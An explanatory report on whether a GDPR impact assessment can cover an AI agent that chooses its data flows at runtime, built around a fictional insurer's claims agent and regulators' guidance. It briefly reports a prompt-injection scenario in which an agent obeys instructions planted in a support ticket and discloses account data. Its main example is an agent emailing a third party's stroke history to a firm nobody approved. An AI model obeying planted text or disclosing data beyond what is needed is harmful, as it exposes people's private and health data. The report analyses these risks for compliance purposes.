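# Can a prior impact assessment cover an AI agent that decides its data flows at runtime?

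## What is a prior impact assessment, and why do agents make it difficult?

A data protection impact assessment (DPIA) is a written assessment of a planned use of personal data that is likely to put people at high risk. Personal data are any information about a person who can be identified, directly or indirectly, and that person is called the data subject. Article 35 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, requires the controller to carry out the assessment "prior to the processing". The controller is the organisation that decides why and how to process the data. A firm that only handles data on the controller's behalf, such as a cloud host, is a processor, and Article 35 does not put the duty on it. The controller must seek the advice of its data protection officer, if it has one, and, where appropriate, the views of data subjects or their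 representatives.

The assessment supports a decision about whether to go ahead. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, adopted a draft standard form in March 2026 and took comments on it until 9 June. The EDPB's *Template [2026] for Data Protection Impact Assessment (‘DPIA’)* (2026) ends with four possible outcomes. The controller can abandon the plan, approve it if the risks that remain after safeguards are acceptable, or approve it on conditions that must be met first. If it cannot reduce the risks enough but still wants to proceed, it consults the supervisory authority, the public body that enforces the GDPR in its country. A responsible official also has to approve the finished document before the processing begins, which works well as long as someone can describe that processing in advance.

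Some of the GDPR's definitions matter more for agents than they did for older software. They are in Article 4, which Luxembourg's data protection authority, the CNPD, publishes as part of *CHAPTER I*. Processing is any operation on personal data, including retrieval, consultation, combination and "disclosure by transmission", so a program that looks up a customer's record has processed it. A recipient is, broadly, any person or body that receives the data, whether an outside company or a processor under contract. Article 4 does not define purpose, but the EDPB form describes it as the specific and explicit reasons for processing the data. In these terms, a data flow is a movement of personal data from a source to a recipient for a purpose. The EU is revising the GDPR, but the member states want to keep its definition of personal data, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating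 stance on Digital Omnibus*.

### From a fixed workflow to an agent

A fictional insurer handles household claims and arranges repair visits. In a conventional system, the customer fills in a web form. A program reads the policy number, fetches the name, address and telephone number from the customer database, and passes them with a damage code to a booking service, a separate company that sends out repairers. A programmer wrote each of those steps in advance, and can give whoever writes the DPIA a short list of two sources, a handful of data items, one recipient and one purpose. The EDPB's form suits a system like this. It has a row for each processor, a column for the recipients of each item of data, and a note recommending diagrams of the data flows.

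Now the insurer replaces the program with an AI agent. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) defines an agent as a system that receives a task in natural language and carries out a series of actions. Under this definition, a language model decides at runtime (while the task is under way) which actions to take, how many, and in what order. The model acts through tools, which are functions such as a database query or an email command.

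An agent works in a loop. The model reads the task and a description of the available tools, then produces a request to use one of them, with details such as the policy number to look up or the words to search for. Ordinary software carries out the request and adds the result to the model's input. The model reads everything again, including its own earlier steps, and chooses the next tool. The loop ends when it produces a final answer instead of another request. Kaptein and colleagues call this series of steps an execution path, and they have seen paths of anywhere from a handful of steps to thousands.

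Not every agent has this much freedom. In *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, describes a spectrum from a rigid coded plan to a language model that breaks down the whole task by itself. The controller also decides how much a human takes part. The agent may just propose actions, need approval before acting, or act while a human watches. The insurer leaves the planning to the model and has a human watch as the agent acts. The agent uses six tools to answer claims emails and arrange repair visits.

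| Tool | What the agent can do with it | Who outside the insurer receives data |
|---|---|---|
| Mailbox | Read incoming claims emails | Nobody |
| Customer database | Look up policies, contact details and notes on past claims | Nobody |
| Calendar | Check which visits staff have already planned | Nobody |
| Web search | Send a query and read the results | The search provider |
| Email | Write to any address | Whoever holds the address |
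| Booking service | Reserve a repair visit | The booking company and its repairer |

If an outside company hosts the language model, that company also receives everything the agent reads. This flow is easy to list because it is the same on every run. The insurer would very likely need a DPIA, because claims emails often contain health information and the EDPB's form lists sensitive data, large-scale processing and innovative technology among the grounds for one.

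### Two runs of one request

A policyholder writes that water came through the kitchen ceiling on Sunday and the stairlift has stopped working. She adds that her husband is just home from hospital and asks whether someone could come before Thursday.

On one run, the agent reads the email and looks up the policy, where it finds her contact details and confirms that she is covered for water damage. It checks the calendar and asks the booking service for Wednesday morning, sending her name, address and telephone number with a note about a damaged ceiling and an electrical fault. It then emails her the appointment. One outside company and the repairer it sends have received her contact details and a description of the damage.

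On another run, with the same email and the same tools, the model starts with the stairlift. It searches the web for an urgent stairlift repair, including the street, the town and the words "patient home from hospital" in the query, and finds a specialist firm. The agent opens the notes on past claims to find out the make of the lift, and also finds there that the husband had a stroke two years ago. It emails the firm the couple's address, the make of the lift and an explanation that the resident cannot manage stairs after a stroke. It then books the ceiling repair as before and writes to the policyholder.

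This time the booking company, the search provider and the stairlift firm all received data. The last two received health information, which the GDPR protects as a special category, about a man who never wrote to the insurer. No tool malfunctioned, the agent stayed within its permissions, and the customer probably got better service.

The search query sends information out as well as bringing it in, which is easy to overlook. The AEPD describes calls to internet tools as "de facto partial outputs", which may reveal personal data although neither the user nor the controller notices them. The query in the example contains no name, but it may still contain personal data, because the GDPR's definition covers information about people who can be identified indirectly. On a short street, a broken stairlift and a recent hospital stay may identify a single household.

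### What the agent decides, and what changes later

The two runs differ in what data the agent read, what it combined or inferred, and where it sent the result. The AEPD treats all of these decisions as part of an agent's autonomy, and each one is itself processing under Article 4.

The agent's choice of what to read matters legally, even within the insurer's own records. Data minimisation allows an organisation to process only the data necessary for its purpose, and whether the agent needed the old claims notes depends on the particular repair. Internal records also contain data about people other than the customer. The AEPD warns that uncontrolled access to an organisation's repositories could lead to "massive data processing" that breaches minimisation.

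Combination and inference are harder to list in advance, because the data may not exist yet. Suppose no record said that the husband could not manage stairs, and the agent inferred it from a note about a stroke, a mention of a hospital and a broken lift. In *Data protection and privacy risks*, part of its work on agentic AI, the UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), says that a system may infer and use special category data even where its stated purpose does not involve any. An inventory of the insurer's databases would not reveal the inference about the husband, though an assessor who thought about stairlifts might foresee it.

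When an agent sends data, it may choose the recipient, the content, or both. With the booking service, the insurer knows the recipient in advance and only the content varies. Web search also has a known recipient, but the query is free text. With email, the agent chooses both. The stairlift firm had no contract with the insurer, and nobody had considered what the firm would do with the message.

These decisions also depend on each other. What the agent reads earlier becomes part of the text it uses to write a later email. Kaptein and colleagues point out that a database read is harmless by itself, but following it with an external email creates a potential leak that inspecting either step alone would not reveal. Assessing the insurer's six tools one at a time would therefore miss much of the problem.

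An agent with no memory could produce both runs in a single afternoon, without anyone changing its model or tools. The insurer might also change the agent itself, for example by replacing the language model or connecting a seventh tool. Someone decides on such a change and can date it, so it could prompt a review of the assessment. An agent with long-term memory can also keep facts from one session and use them in the next, and the AEPD notes that some designs build a continuously updated profile of the user. Such an agent may handle the thousandth claim differently from the first even though no engineer altered it, so there may be no dated decision to prompt a review.

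### Is this different from a human claims handler?

A claims handler with a telephone and a search engine could have done everything in the second run, and nobody expects a DPIA to predict each call a handler makes. The AEPD argues similarly, using the example of an agent that books business travel. It suggests that organisations first imagine an office assistant or a travel agency doing the same job, because the analysis of purpose, minimisation and lawfulness will be the same, and only then consider what the agent adds.

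The insurer still has to meet its legal obligations when software made the choice. The ICO says that agents are not legal entities and that the organisation remains responsible for what its agents do with personal information.

Still, an agent adds considerably to the difficulty. A handler who phones a stairlift firm will usually sense that the firm doesn't need to know about the stroke, and can explain the decision to a manager. According to the AEPD, a single different token (the small unit of text that a model produces) or a delay in a tool's response can change an agent's entire plan. The ICO adds that agents are designed to work with limited human involvement, so an unintended use of data may go on for longer before anyone notices. Strangers can also send messages to a claims mailbox. In one of Kaptein and colleagues' scenarios, a customer service agent reads a support ticket containing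 planted instructions, follows them, and discloses account data.

Sources disagree somewhat about how much of this unpredictability is unavoidable. Kaptein and colleagues treat it as part of what makes agents useful, and conclude that there is no single behaviour to verify before launch. The AEPD also calls advance verification "fragile", because the same input can lead to very different actions over time. But it denies that the problem is inherent in agents, and blames implementations that lack strict control over sources, services and memory. These positions may be closer than they look, because such control usually makes an agent less flexible. For example, the insurer could remove web search and let the agent email only the person who wrote in. The second run would then be impossible, and a member of staff would have to deal with the stairlift. The ICO likewise found that choices about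 which data and tools a system can access affect how data protection law applies to it.

Article 35 requires the controller to assess the "envisaged processing operations". Suppose the insurer's DPIA, approved before launch, lists the mailbox, the database and the calendar as sources, the booking company and the search provider as recipients, and claims handling as the purpose. The stairlift firm that received the email about the stroke is not listed. On a strict reading, the assessment does not cover that flow, and the insurer goes outside its own DPIA whenever the agent shares data with a new contact. The insurer could have avoided this by writing that the agent may contact third parties as needed to settle claims. That wording would cover the stairlift firm and almost anyone else, but nobody would have considered whether a repairer needs to know about a stroke. The ICO counts purposes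 "set too broadly", to allow for open-ended tasks, among the new risks of agentic AI. What, then, would it mean for an assessment to "cover" an unlisted flow?

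## What must the assessment describe before processing starts?

Article 35 of the GDPR requires the controller to describe its "envisaged processing operations" and doesn't mention data flows or recipients. An operation is normally a type of activity, such as retrieving policy records or sending contact details to a repairer. The insurer's old web form sent data to the booking service thousands of times under one DPIA, and no regulator would expect a separate entry for each booking. The assessment can therefore cover the stairlift email without naming the firm, provided the insurer described and assessed that type of disclosure and the law allows types to be defined that broadly.

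### What Article 35 requires

Article 35(1) tells controllers to judge whether a type of processing is likely to be high-risk from its nature, scope, context and purposes, and it singles out new technologies. Article 35(3) adds three cases that always need one:

- systematic and extensive automated evaluation of people, leading to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects on them
- large-scale processing of special category data, such as health information, or of data about criminal convictions
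- large-scale, systematic monitoring of a publicly accessible area

The insurer probably falls under the second, although the GDPR does not define "large scale". If the agent also began to refuse claims, the first might apply as well. For less obvious cases, the EDPB has endorsed guidelines, WP 248 rev.01, which its predecessor revised in October 2017. They list nine warning signs and advise that processing with two of them will usually need a DPIA. The insurer's agent has at least four, because it uses sensitive data, works on a large scale, relies on new technology, and combines datasets whenever it reads a customer's email alongside old claims notes.

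Article 35(7) of the GDPR sets the assessment's minimum contents. The law firm Matheson's *EDPB adopts common DPIA template* summarises them as a description of the envisaged operations and their purposes, an assessment of whether the processing is necessary and proportionate, an assessment of the risks to individuals, and the measures that will address those risks and demonstrate compliance. The GDPR requires the description to be "systematic", which suggests that a paragraph about handling claims efficiently is not enough.

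Necessity may be the most awkward part for the insurer. The EDPB's *Template [2026] for Data Protection Impact Assessment (‘DPIA’) Explainer* (2026), which accompanies the board's draft form, asks controllers to show that the processing is effective and the least intrusive option, with evidence about the alternatives they considered. The insurer's old program is an obvious alternative, because it arranged repairs with two sources and one recipient. The insurer would have to explain in the DPIA what customers gain from an agent that can also search the web and email anyone. A good answer may be that the old program could do nothing about a stairlift.

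The next step is proportionality, which means weighing the benefits of the processing against its effects on people. The insurer cannot do that for a disclosure it has not thought of. Unless it realises that the agent might tell a repairer about a stroke, it cannot judge whether the repairer needs to know or choose a safeguard against the disclosure. Gaps in the description therefore carry over into the rest of the assessment.

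### When the controller must consult the authority

Article 36 requires the controller to consult the supervisory authority before processing if the DPIA indicates a high risk "in the absence of measures taken by the controller". Under the narrower reading in WP 248, the controller must consult if the residual risk, meaning the risk that remains after the planned safeguards, is still high. The EDPB's form takes the same approach. A literal reading would require consultation for almost every DPIA, since a high risk is the reason for writing one.

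The authority then has up to eight weeks to respond, and Matheson notes that it can take six more if the processing is complex. The authority gives written advice if it thinks the plan would break the law, and it can also use its other powers, including banning the processing.

One of WP 248's examples of a residual risk that is too high comes close to the insurer's situation. In that example, the risk seems obviously bound to occur because the controller cannot reduce the number of people who get access to the data, given the way it shares or distributes them. With an agent that can email anything it has read to any address, the insurer is arguably in that position and would have to restrict the agent or consult the authority. Consultation would not make the agent more predictable, and the authority's staff would be working from the same incomplete description as the insurer's staff.

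### Two passages that allow some flexibility

The last sentence of Article 35(1) lets one assessment address "a set of similar processing operations that present similar high risks". WP 248 interprets similarity in terms of nature, scope, context, purpose and risk. Its examples include a railway operator that covers video surveillance in all its stations with a single DPIA, and a group of local authorities that share one DPIA when each is installing a similar camera system.

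This helps the insurer up to a point. Suppose it has contracts with 300 repairers, and the agent picks one for each job and sends a name, an address and a description of the damage. Those disclosures resemble each other at least as closely as the railway's stations do, so one assessment could cover them all, including disclosures to repairers who sign up later on the same terms. The stairlift email differed because it contained health information, went to a firm without a contract, and concerned a man who had not contacted the insurer. It shared a general purpose with the other disclosures, but Article 35(1) also requires similar risks.

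The other passage, in WP 248, advises controllers to start the DPIA as early as practicable in the design, "even if some of the processing operations are still unknown". That line is about the design stage of a project, so it is weak support for a loose description of an agent once processing is due to start. The guidelines also recommend updating the assessment as the project develops and repeating steps when technical choices change the risks. This advice rests on the assumption that the unknowns will shrink as the engineers make decisions. With an agent, some unknowns remain after the engineers have finished, because they depend on what the model does on each run.

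The passage is also advice about when to start, and Article 35 still requires the controller to carry out the assessment before the processing. It therefore does not clearly allow the controller to approve a DPIA with important operations missing. However, WP 248 calls the DPIA a continual process, especially for processing that is dynamic and subject to change, and says that the likely need for later updates is no excuse for postponing the first version. This fits the separate duty in Article 35(11) to review an assessment when the risk changes. WP 248 clearly allows for an imperfect first version, but it dates from 2017 and does not address operations that stay unknown until they happen.

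### Filling in the EDPB's form

The EDPB's draft form turns Article 35(7) into a long series of tables. Controllers may use another method, but the EDPB says they should always document at least the information the form covers. For the insurer's agent, the form might look like this.

| Part of the form | What the insurer can write before launch | What it cannot settle before launch |
|---|---|---|
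| Controller and processors | Itself, the company that hosts the model, and any other contractor that handles data on its behalf | The role of firms the agent finds for itself |
| Scope of the DPIA | Household claims and repair visits, using six tools | How to justify leaving out recipients it has not foreseen |
| Personal data | Contact details, policy numbers, damage reports, past claims, health details in emails | What the agent will infer |
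| Purposes | Answering claims emails and arranging repairs | Very little |
| Transfers outside the EU | Where the model host and the search provider process data | Where a newly found firm is based |
| Functional description and flow diagram | The tools, the internal sources and the regular recipients | The order of steps, the combinations of data, and where emails go |
| Supporting assets | The model, the tools, the databases, staff and contracts | Very little |
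| Legal basis and grounds for using health data | A basis for handling the claim itself | A ground for each unexpected use of health data |
| Recipients and retention, for each item of data | The booking company and its repairers | What other recipients will get and how long they will keep it |
| Safeguards | Access limits, instructions to the model, a human who watches | Evidence that they work in live use |
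| Risks | Disclosure through searches and emails, and its possible effects | Reliable estimates of likelihood |
| Advice, views and decision | The data protection officer's advice, customers' views, the final decision | Nothing, although all three rely on the parts above |

Purposes, tools and internal sources are easy to describe before processing starts. The EDPB lists programming interfaces and models as examples of supporting assets, and it lets the controller group assets by function and keep the detailed inventory in separate technical documents. The insurer's six tools can easily be described this way.

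Recipients are harder to describe. The form has a column for the recipients of each item of data and another for the justification. The explainer leaves open whether the controller must name the recipients or can give a category such as "local repair firms". Under Article 30 of the GDPR, organisations must keep a record of their processing, but the record need only list "categories of recipients". It would be odd if a DPIA had to be more specific about recipients the controller cannot yet know, so a category is probably acceptable in principle. The insurer would then have to justify sharing each item of data with that category, which would be easy for an address but hard for the husband's medical history.

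Transfers outside the EU raise a similar problem. The form has a yes-or-no box for them and asks for details and the safeguards that apply. The insurer can check beforehand where its model host and search provider are based. But if the agent emails a manufacturer outside the EU for a spare part, a lawful transfer may depend on an official decision that the country protects data adequately, or on contract terms that both sides have accepted. An agent that emails a manufacturer a minute after finding it will not have arranged those terms.

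The EDPB also asks whether the controller combines the data with other datasets. The insurer can truthfully answer yes, but that answer is not very informative. The insurer could list the pairs of sources the agent might combine, but not what the agent would learn from them.

For the old program, the insurer could draw the recommended flow diagram as a line from the web form through the database to the booking service. With six tools, there are 6¹⁰, or about 60 million, possible sequences of ten tool calls, even ignoring what each call contains. Most would make no sense for a claim, but the insurer cannot draw even the sensible ones separately. A more practical diagram has the model in the middle and an arrow to and from each tool. It would be accurate and show which tools lead outside the company, with the arrow from the email tool ending at "any address".

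Health data need a further justification. The GDPR prohibits their use unless a listed exception applies, and the form requires the controller to choose one for each special category of data. The husband had not given explicit consent. The exception for vital interests applies only if a person is incapable of consenting. The exception for legal claims might cover some health information in an insurance dispute, but it hardly extends to telling a stairlift company about a stroke. The insurer may find no exception for that email, and the disclosure would then be unlawful however carefully the DPIA described it.

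The form also has a status box for each safeguard, with the options "planned", "partially implemented" and "implemented". For a safeguard marked as implemented, the EDPB wants it to operate effectively in the live environment, "not just on paper", with evidence that it works. Giving the model an instruction not to share medical details is not evidence that the model follows it. Before launch there is no live environment to collect evidence from, so the insurer may have to mark many of its safeguards as planned or partially implemented.

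The insurer then has to score the risks. The usual formula, according to the EDPB, is risk = likelihood × severity, with two to five levels on each scale. For an agent, the score depends heavily on whether likelihood is measured per claim or per year. Suppose the agent discloses unnecessary health information in one claim in 2,000, and the insurer handles 40,000 claims a year. Such a disclosure is very unlikely on any particular claim, but it will happen about 20 times a year. The insurer, as controller, is asked on the form to explain what its likelihood levels mean, and it should say whether they are per claim or per year. It also cannot accept a risk on low likelihood alone, because the EDPB warns that a rare event may be unacceptable if the consequences are extremely serious.

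### Did the agent work as designed?

The form separates two kinds of risk. Paragraph 32 of the explainer covers risks that exist "even if everything works exactly as designed", for example because the controller keeps data for a long time. Paragraph 35 covers risks that arise when something does not go as intended because of a bug, a mistake or an attack. The EDPB's examples include staff exceeding their authorised use and "sending data to the wrong recipient".

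Some of the agent's risks are easy to classify. It is an attack if a stranger plants instructions in a claims email and the agent follows them. It is an operational error if the model gets one letter of an address wrong and writes to somebody else. The model host's access to everything the agent reads is a result of the design.

The stairlift email is harder to classify. The EDPB describes the root cause of the paragraph 35 risks as a deviation from "the intended, compliant state". The email could count as a deviation because nobody at the insurer intended to tell a repair firm about a stroke, and a disclosure that breaches data minimisation is not compliant. But no component failed, and the agent used a permission that the insurer had deliberately given it. The email could therefore be a paragraph 32 risk instead, since the EDPB lists "wrong design and weaknesses" among the sources of those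 risks.

Treating it as a design risk seems better, because the insurer's only decision about email recipients was to let the model choose them, which left no rule for the agent to deviate from. If the insurer had prohibited sending health information to repairers and the agent had sent it anyway, calling that a deviation would be much more convincing.

The choice matters because in paragraph 34 the EDPB tells controllers to use the results of the first section, on risks from the design, when they weigh the benefits of the processing against the harm. Both kinds of risk end up in the same scored list, but an insurer that put the stairlift email only under deviations could treat it as an occasional accident and leave it out of that comparison. The insurer would then never have to justify giving the model so much freedom. The EDPB accepts some repetition between sections, so a cautious controller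 could enter the risk in both.

### Will the form become compulsory?

The form is still voluntary. The EDPB said it would finalise the text after the June consultation, and national authorities would then either adopt it as their only template or make their own templates compatible with it. It encouraged organisations to use the draft in the meantime. No final version appears to have come out by early December 2026, so the wording of particular fields may still change.

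A change in the law could make it compulsory. On 19 November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law (European Parliament, *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*). According to Matheson, the EDPB would draw up EU-wide lists of processing that does and does not need a DPIA, together with a common template and methodology, and the Commission would adopt them. These changes would affect who has to write a DPIA and in what format, but a DPIA would still have to describe the envisaged operations.

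Reactions to this part of the package have been fairly mild. According to the legal news site Lexgo, the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, welcomed common rules but wanted the EDPB to be in charge of them. The digital rights network EDRi (2026) was more worried, warning that longer lists of exempt processing could weaken preventive safeguards and reduce the role of prior consultation. That would matter for agents if a list exempted a category like "customer service" regardless of the tools involved.

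For now, the insurer has to work with Article 35 as it stands, because the proposal is not close to becoming law. The member states agreed their position in October 2026, but White reports that negotiations between the institutions cannot begin until the European Parliament has one too. Two of the Parliament's committees published a joint draft in June, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). *Digital Omnibus*, by the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv, reported in December that the Parliament's talks had paused because its largest group was divided.

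### How a regulator and a court have judged inadequate assessments

A controller that fails to carry out a proper DPIA risks a fine of up to €10 million or 2% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. But few decisions examine a DPIA's content in detail. Two of the best known come from the United Kingdom, which kept a very similar Article 35 after it left the EU.

The first concerned "My AI", a chatbot using OpenAI's technology that Snap launched in its messaging app Snapchat in early 2023. In October 2023 the ICO issued a preliminary enforcement notice after provisionally finding that Snap's pre-launch assessment did not adequately cover the privacy risks of generative AI, particularly for users aged 13 to 17. A final notice could have forced Snap to withdraw the chatbot in the UK until it produced an adequate assessment. Snap carried out a more thorough review and revised its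 assessment. In May 2024 the ICO announced that it was satisfied with the new version and closed the case without a final notice.

The ICO accepted that Snap had complied with Article 35 even though nobody could list in advance what teenagers would type into My AI or what it would reply. Unpredictable content therefore does not seem to make a DPIA impossible. But Snap knew which companies would receive the messages. The insurer's web search is much like this, because the free text goes to a known provider. Its email tool is different because the agent also chooses who receives the data. The ICO accepted Snap's assessment more than a year after the launch, so corrections can come late.

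Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, challenged South Wales Police's use of facial recognition cameras, which scanned people's faces in public places and compared them with a watchlist. The High Court rejected his claim in 2019. It found the force's DPIA adequate and was reluctant to second-guess an assessment that the police had made conscientiously. In August 2020 the Court of Appeal reversed that finding in *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police*.

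The Court of Appeal objected mainly to how much discretion the rules left to individual officers. The rules did not say clearly enough who could go on a watchlist or where the police could use the cameras. This made the interference with people's right to private life unlawful. The police had assumed in their DPIA that they were not infringing that right. The court held that, as a result, the DPIA had failed to assess the risks properly and to set out measures against the dangers of such wide discretion.

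The insurer's case is fairly similar. The police had described their technology in some detail, but the problem was the choices that the description left open. An agent that decides whom to email and what to tell them also has wide discretion, and a DPIA could describe all six tools accurately without limiting that discretion.

The comparison has limits. The court applied section 64 of the Data Protection Act 2018, which governs DPIAs by the police and differs slightly from Article 35. Its reasoning also depended on the human rights rule that the law must define the state's powers clearly, and that rule does not bind a private insurer in the same way. The court objected that the rules gave officers too little guidance on how to choose people and streets, but it did not require the police to name every one in advance.

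## What do data protection authorities ask of organisations that deploy agents?

The ICO's case against Snap and the *Bridges* judgment both concerned systems with far less freedom than the insurer's agent. Since January 2026, the data protection authorities of the UK, Spain and Ireland have written about agents. All three want organisations to consider the risks before launch, and the British and Spanish authorities also recommend checks that continue while the agent is in use. They differ on how much control an organisation should have over an agent before approving it.

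### Which documents are there, and do they bind anyone?

The AEPD's guidelines are the most detailed. They run to 71 pages and include a long catalogue of possible safeguards, although the AEPD calls them an "introductory study".

The UK's ICO published a report on agentic AI in January. The report's *Next steps* chapter lists workshops with industry and a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decision-making. In May the ICO (2026) added dedicated guidance on agents to its plans for 2026/27. It then ran a call for evidence from 8 October to 20 November. *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (Rijo, 2026) describes a 37-page document with six themes, each with a section headed "Our expectations". On 13 November the ICO published *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report on agents and language models in online advertising.

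Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) leads the supervision of many large technology companies because they have their European headquarters there. Its *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) describes the DPC's work on AI products from 2021 to 2025. The DPC published its *DPC statement on AI agents* on 4 December 2026.

| Document | Purpose | Legal weight |
|---|---|---|
| AEPD guidelines, February 2026 | Explain how agents affect compliance with the GDPR | The regulator's view of the law, not binding in itself |
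| ICO report, January 2026 | Explore how agents may develop and what risks they bring | Not formal guidance |
| ICO call for evidence, October 2026 | Gather material for guidance and the statutory code | Not binding, but the ICO will take the later code into account when it enforces the law |
| ICO advertising report, November 2026 | Apply existing law to one industry | Project findings that will inform the code |
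| Data Protection Commission report, September 2026 | Share lessons from supervising AI products | An account of past work, not a set of rules |
| Data Protection Commission statement, December 2026 | Announce commitments by technology companies | The authority may take regulatory action where necessary |

The GDPR binds the insurer whatever the status of these documents. As an EU company, the insurer is supervised by its own national authority, so the British documents can guide it only by analogy, but UK and EU data protection law are still similar.

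### Does adding an agent call for a new assessment?

The AEPD treats an agent as a means of carrying out processing, like a database or a member of staff. One agent may serve several kinds of processing, and a company might need a DPIA for only some of them. The AEPD does not consider a DPIA compulsory every time an agent is used just because agents are a new technology. However, a controller that already has an approved DPIA for the processing should review it when introducing an agent.

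The AEPD also requires "a new cycle of risk management" whenever a controller adds an agent, whether or not there is a DPIA. It bases this on Article 24 of the GDPR, which requires controllers to choose safeguards that suit the nature, scope, context and purposes of the processing and the risks to people. An agent changes at least the nature of the processing, so the existing safeguards may no longer be suitable. The controller must identify the risks again, rank them and decide what to do about each. The risk may turn out to be lower, since an agent can shield staff from tracking when it uses websites on their behalf.

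The insurer therefore cannot reuse the DPIA for its old web form. The AEPD recommends going through LIINE4DU, its list of ten threats, which include linking, identification, inaccuracy and disclosure. Someone doing this would have to ask what the agent could learn by linking a claims email to old claims notes. They might not think of a stairlift, but they would probably realise that the agent could piece together someone's state of health.

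The ICO likewise applies the usual high-risk test for a DPIA, and says organisations must work out how they will meet their obligations before processing begins. It also says an organisation should assess whether its agent could infer and use special category data, even if the agent's purpose doesn't involve such data. If it could, the organisation needs a legal basis and a valid exception for using the data, and should tell people about the possibility. Alternatively, it can look for technical ways to stop the agent from making or using such inferences.

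The ICO's test depends on what an agent could do, so it seems harder to meet for an agent with broad access than for one with narrow access, even if both usually behave well. The insurer would have to settle before launch whether its agent could infer anything about a customer's health. The exceptions that might cover the stairlift email are weak, so the better option is probably to restrict the agent.

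The AEPD distinguishes a risk, which may or may not happen, from a "critical impact", which is certain. Its example is a system that records everything a person communicates. Even if nobody leaks the recordings, the system has already affected that person's rights. The controller must show that a critical impact is proportionate, and can often reduce it only by redefining the processing. Critical impacts are similar to the EDPB's category of risks that exist when everything works as designed. In the insurer's design, the model host's access to each claims email would be a critical impact, while the stairlift email would be a risk.

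The Irish Data Protection Commission describes its supervision as a voluntary "quasi-regulatory sandbox", in which its staff discuss a product with the developer and try to find serious risks before it reaches the European market. This is separate from the compulsory consultation under Article 36. The unit that produced the September report deals with multinational technology companies, so the firm that built the insurer's model is more likely to benefit than the insurer. The report has a chapter on good documentation and common pitfalls, but its lessons come from products supervised up to 2025. Its glossary defines large language models but not agents, and its definition of a DPIA follows Article 35.

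An advance assessment also depends on somebody knowing that the agent exists. The ICO notes that employees may try out agents in their daily work, or create one for a single task and delete it soon afterwards, without the data protection officer ever hearing of it. The AEPD has the same concern about tools that let untrained staff connect services to a model in minutes. It wants the managers responsible for operations, IT and quality to take part in introducing an agent, along with the data protection officer where appropriate. If a claims handler at the insurer built a private assistant on top of the shared mailbox, the DPIA for the official agent would not cover it.

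### How specific must the purpose and the access be?

The ICO responds to vague purposes by asking organisations to divide the work into stages and specify a purpose for each. Developing an agent and operating it are different stages that use different data for different reasons. For example, if the insurer tests its agent on last year's claims emails, it needs one purpose for that test and another for handling this year's claims.

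A narrow purpose would also have helped with the stairlift. If the insurer had written "arranging repairs of damage covered by a household policy", a reviewer of the agent's work could have checked whether the policy covered the stairlift. If it did not, the email to the specialist firm fell outside that purpose, even if it was meant kindly. A broad purpose like "helping customers after an accident" would cover almost any email.

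The ICO expects that agents may one day find new uses for data on their own, including data that the organisation collected for another purpose. Controllers normally check whether a new use is compatible with the original purpose through a compatibility assessment, but an agent may arrive at a new use halfway through a task, when nobody is available to make that check. Rijo (2026) reports in *UK ICO puts 30 questions to AI agent builders before November 20* that the ICO has asked for real examples of how organisations handle this, which suggests that it does not yet have a standard method to recommend. By his count, three of the ICO's 30 requests for evidence concern fairness and purpose limitation, compared with eight on transparency, though these counts are weak evidence of the ICO's priorities.

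Both authorities are more definite about access. The ICO says an organisation may not give an agent access to information just because it might be useful later. Some of the people and companies it consulted wanted the organisation or user to choose at the start what the agent can see, perhaps with wider access once it has proved reliable. Others argued that an agent with more context performs better and gives more personal results. The ICO acknowledges that too little access would limit what agents can do, but its position is closer to the first group's. It says that compliant development will depend on tools for managing access, and compares this to least privilege, the security practice of giving each user only the access their job requires.

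In an example from the AEPD, an agent needs to find out whether an employee is on the guest list for an event. It could download the list and process every guest's data, or it could ask the organiser about that one name. A human assistant would have the same choice, and whether the assistant is a human or an agent, the outcome depends on how the employer designed the task and what instructions it gave. The AEPD applies the same reasoning to single steps within a task. An agent that checks the grammar of an email does not need the recipient's name, and the software that sends the email does not need to analyse its content.

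The insurer could redesign its database tool along these lines. The tool could return the contact details and whether the policy covers water damage, instead of the whole customer record. The agent would have to request notes on past claims separately and give a reason. In the stairlift case, the agent was looking up the make of the lift, and a tool that returned just that would have kept the stroke out of the model's input. The insurer could describe this tool fully in its DPIA without predicting which claims would need it. The AEPD's lists of approved services work on a similar principle.

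### Who is responsible when the agent finds a new recipient?

The AEPD expects the controller to design and document the data flows, identify the third parties involved in each system, and determine each third party's legal role. A service that receives no personal data and cannot link a request to a particular user has no role under the GDPR. One that receives personal data to carry out a task for the controller is a processor. A company that receives the data for its own activities is usually a controller itself. The AEPD gives the example of a health insurer that receives a patient's treatment costs from a clinic's agent.

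In the stairlift case, one email led to three different relationships for the insurer. The company hosting the model is a processor. Under the AEPD's approach, the search provider would probably be one too, because the query contained personal data. The insurer would then need a data processing contract with it, which an ordinary public search engine may not offer. The stairlift firm, which the agent involved without asking anyone, looks more like a separate controller, since it would use the address and the note about the stroke to plan its own work.

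The AEPD adds that when an agent brings in recipients the controller did not foresee, the controller must tell people who those recipients are. The GDPR allows a privacy notice to name only categories of recipients, so "repair firms" might be enough in many cases. The AEPD's wording is stricter because it refers to the recipients' identity. To follow it closely, an insurer would have to record each new recipient and inform the people concerned, which is possible with a few new firms a month but tedious with hundreds.

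The AEPD requires controllers that transfer personal data outside the EU to ensure that the legal safeguards are in place, inform people, and enter the destination country in their records. A controller that cannot provide the safeguards should consider redesigning the agent or choosing a different type. The insurer in the earlier example should therefore probably not let the agent send personal data to the foreign manufacturer.

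The UK's ICO places responsibility on the whole supply chain. It accepts that developers and deployers do not fully control how an agent behaves, but it bases an organisation's responsibility on the decisions it does control, which are whether to deploy the agent and how much risk to accept. Suppliers should have good governance in place before they sell a system and make sure it suits the customer's tasks. When the call for evidence opened, the ICO's Richard Nevinson said that autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance" (Stan, 2026, *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*).

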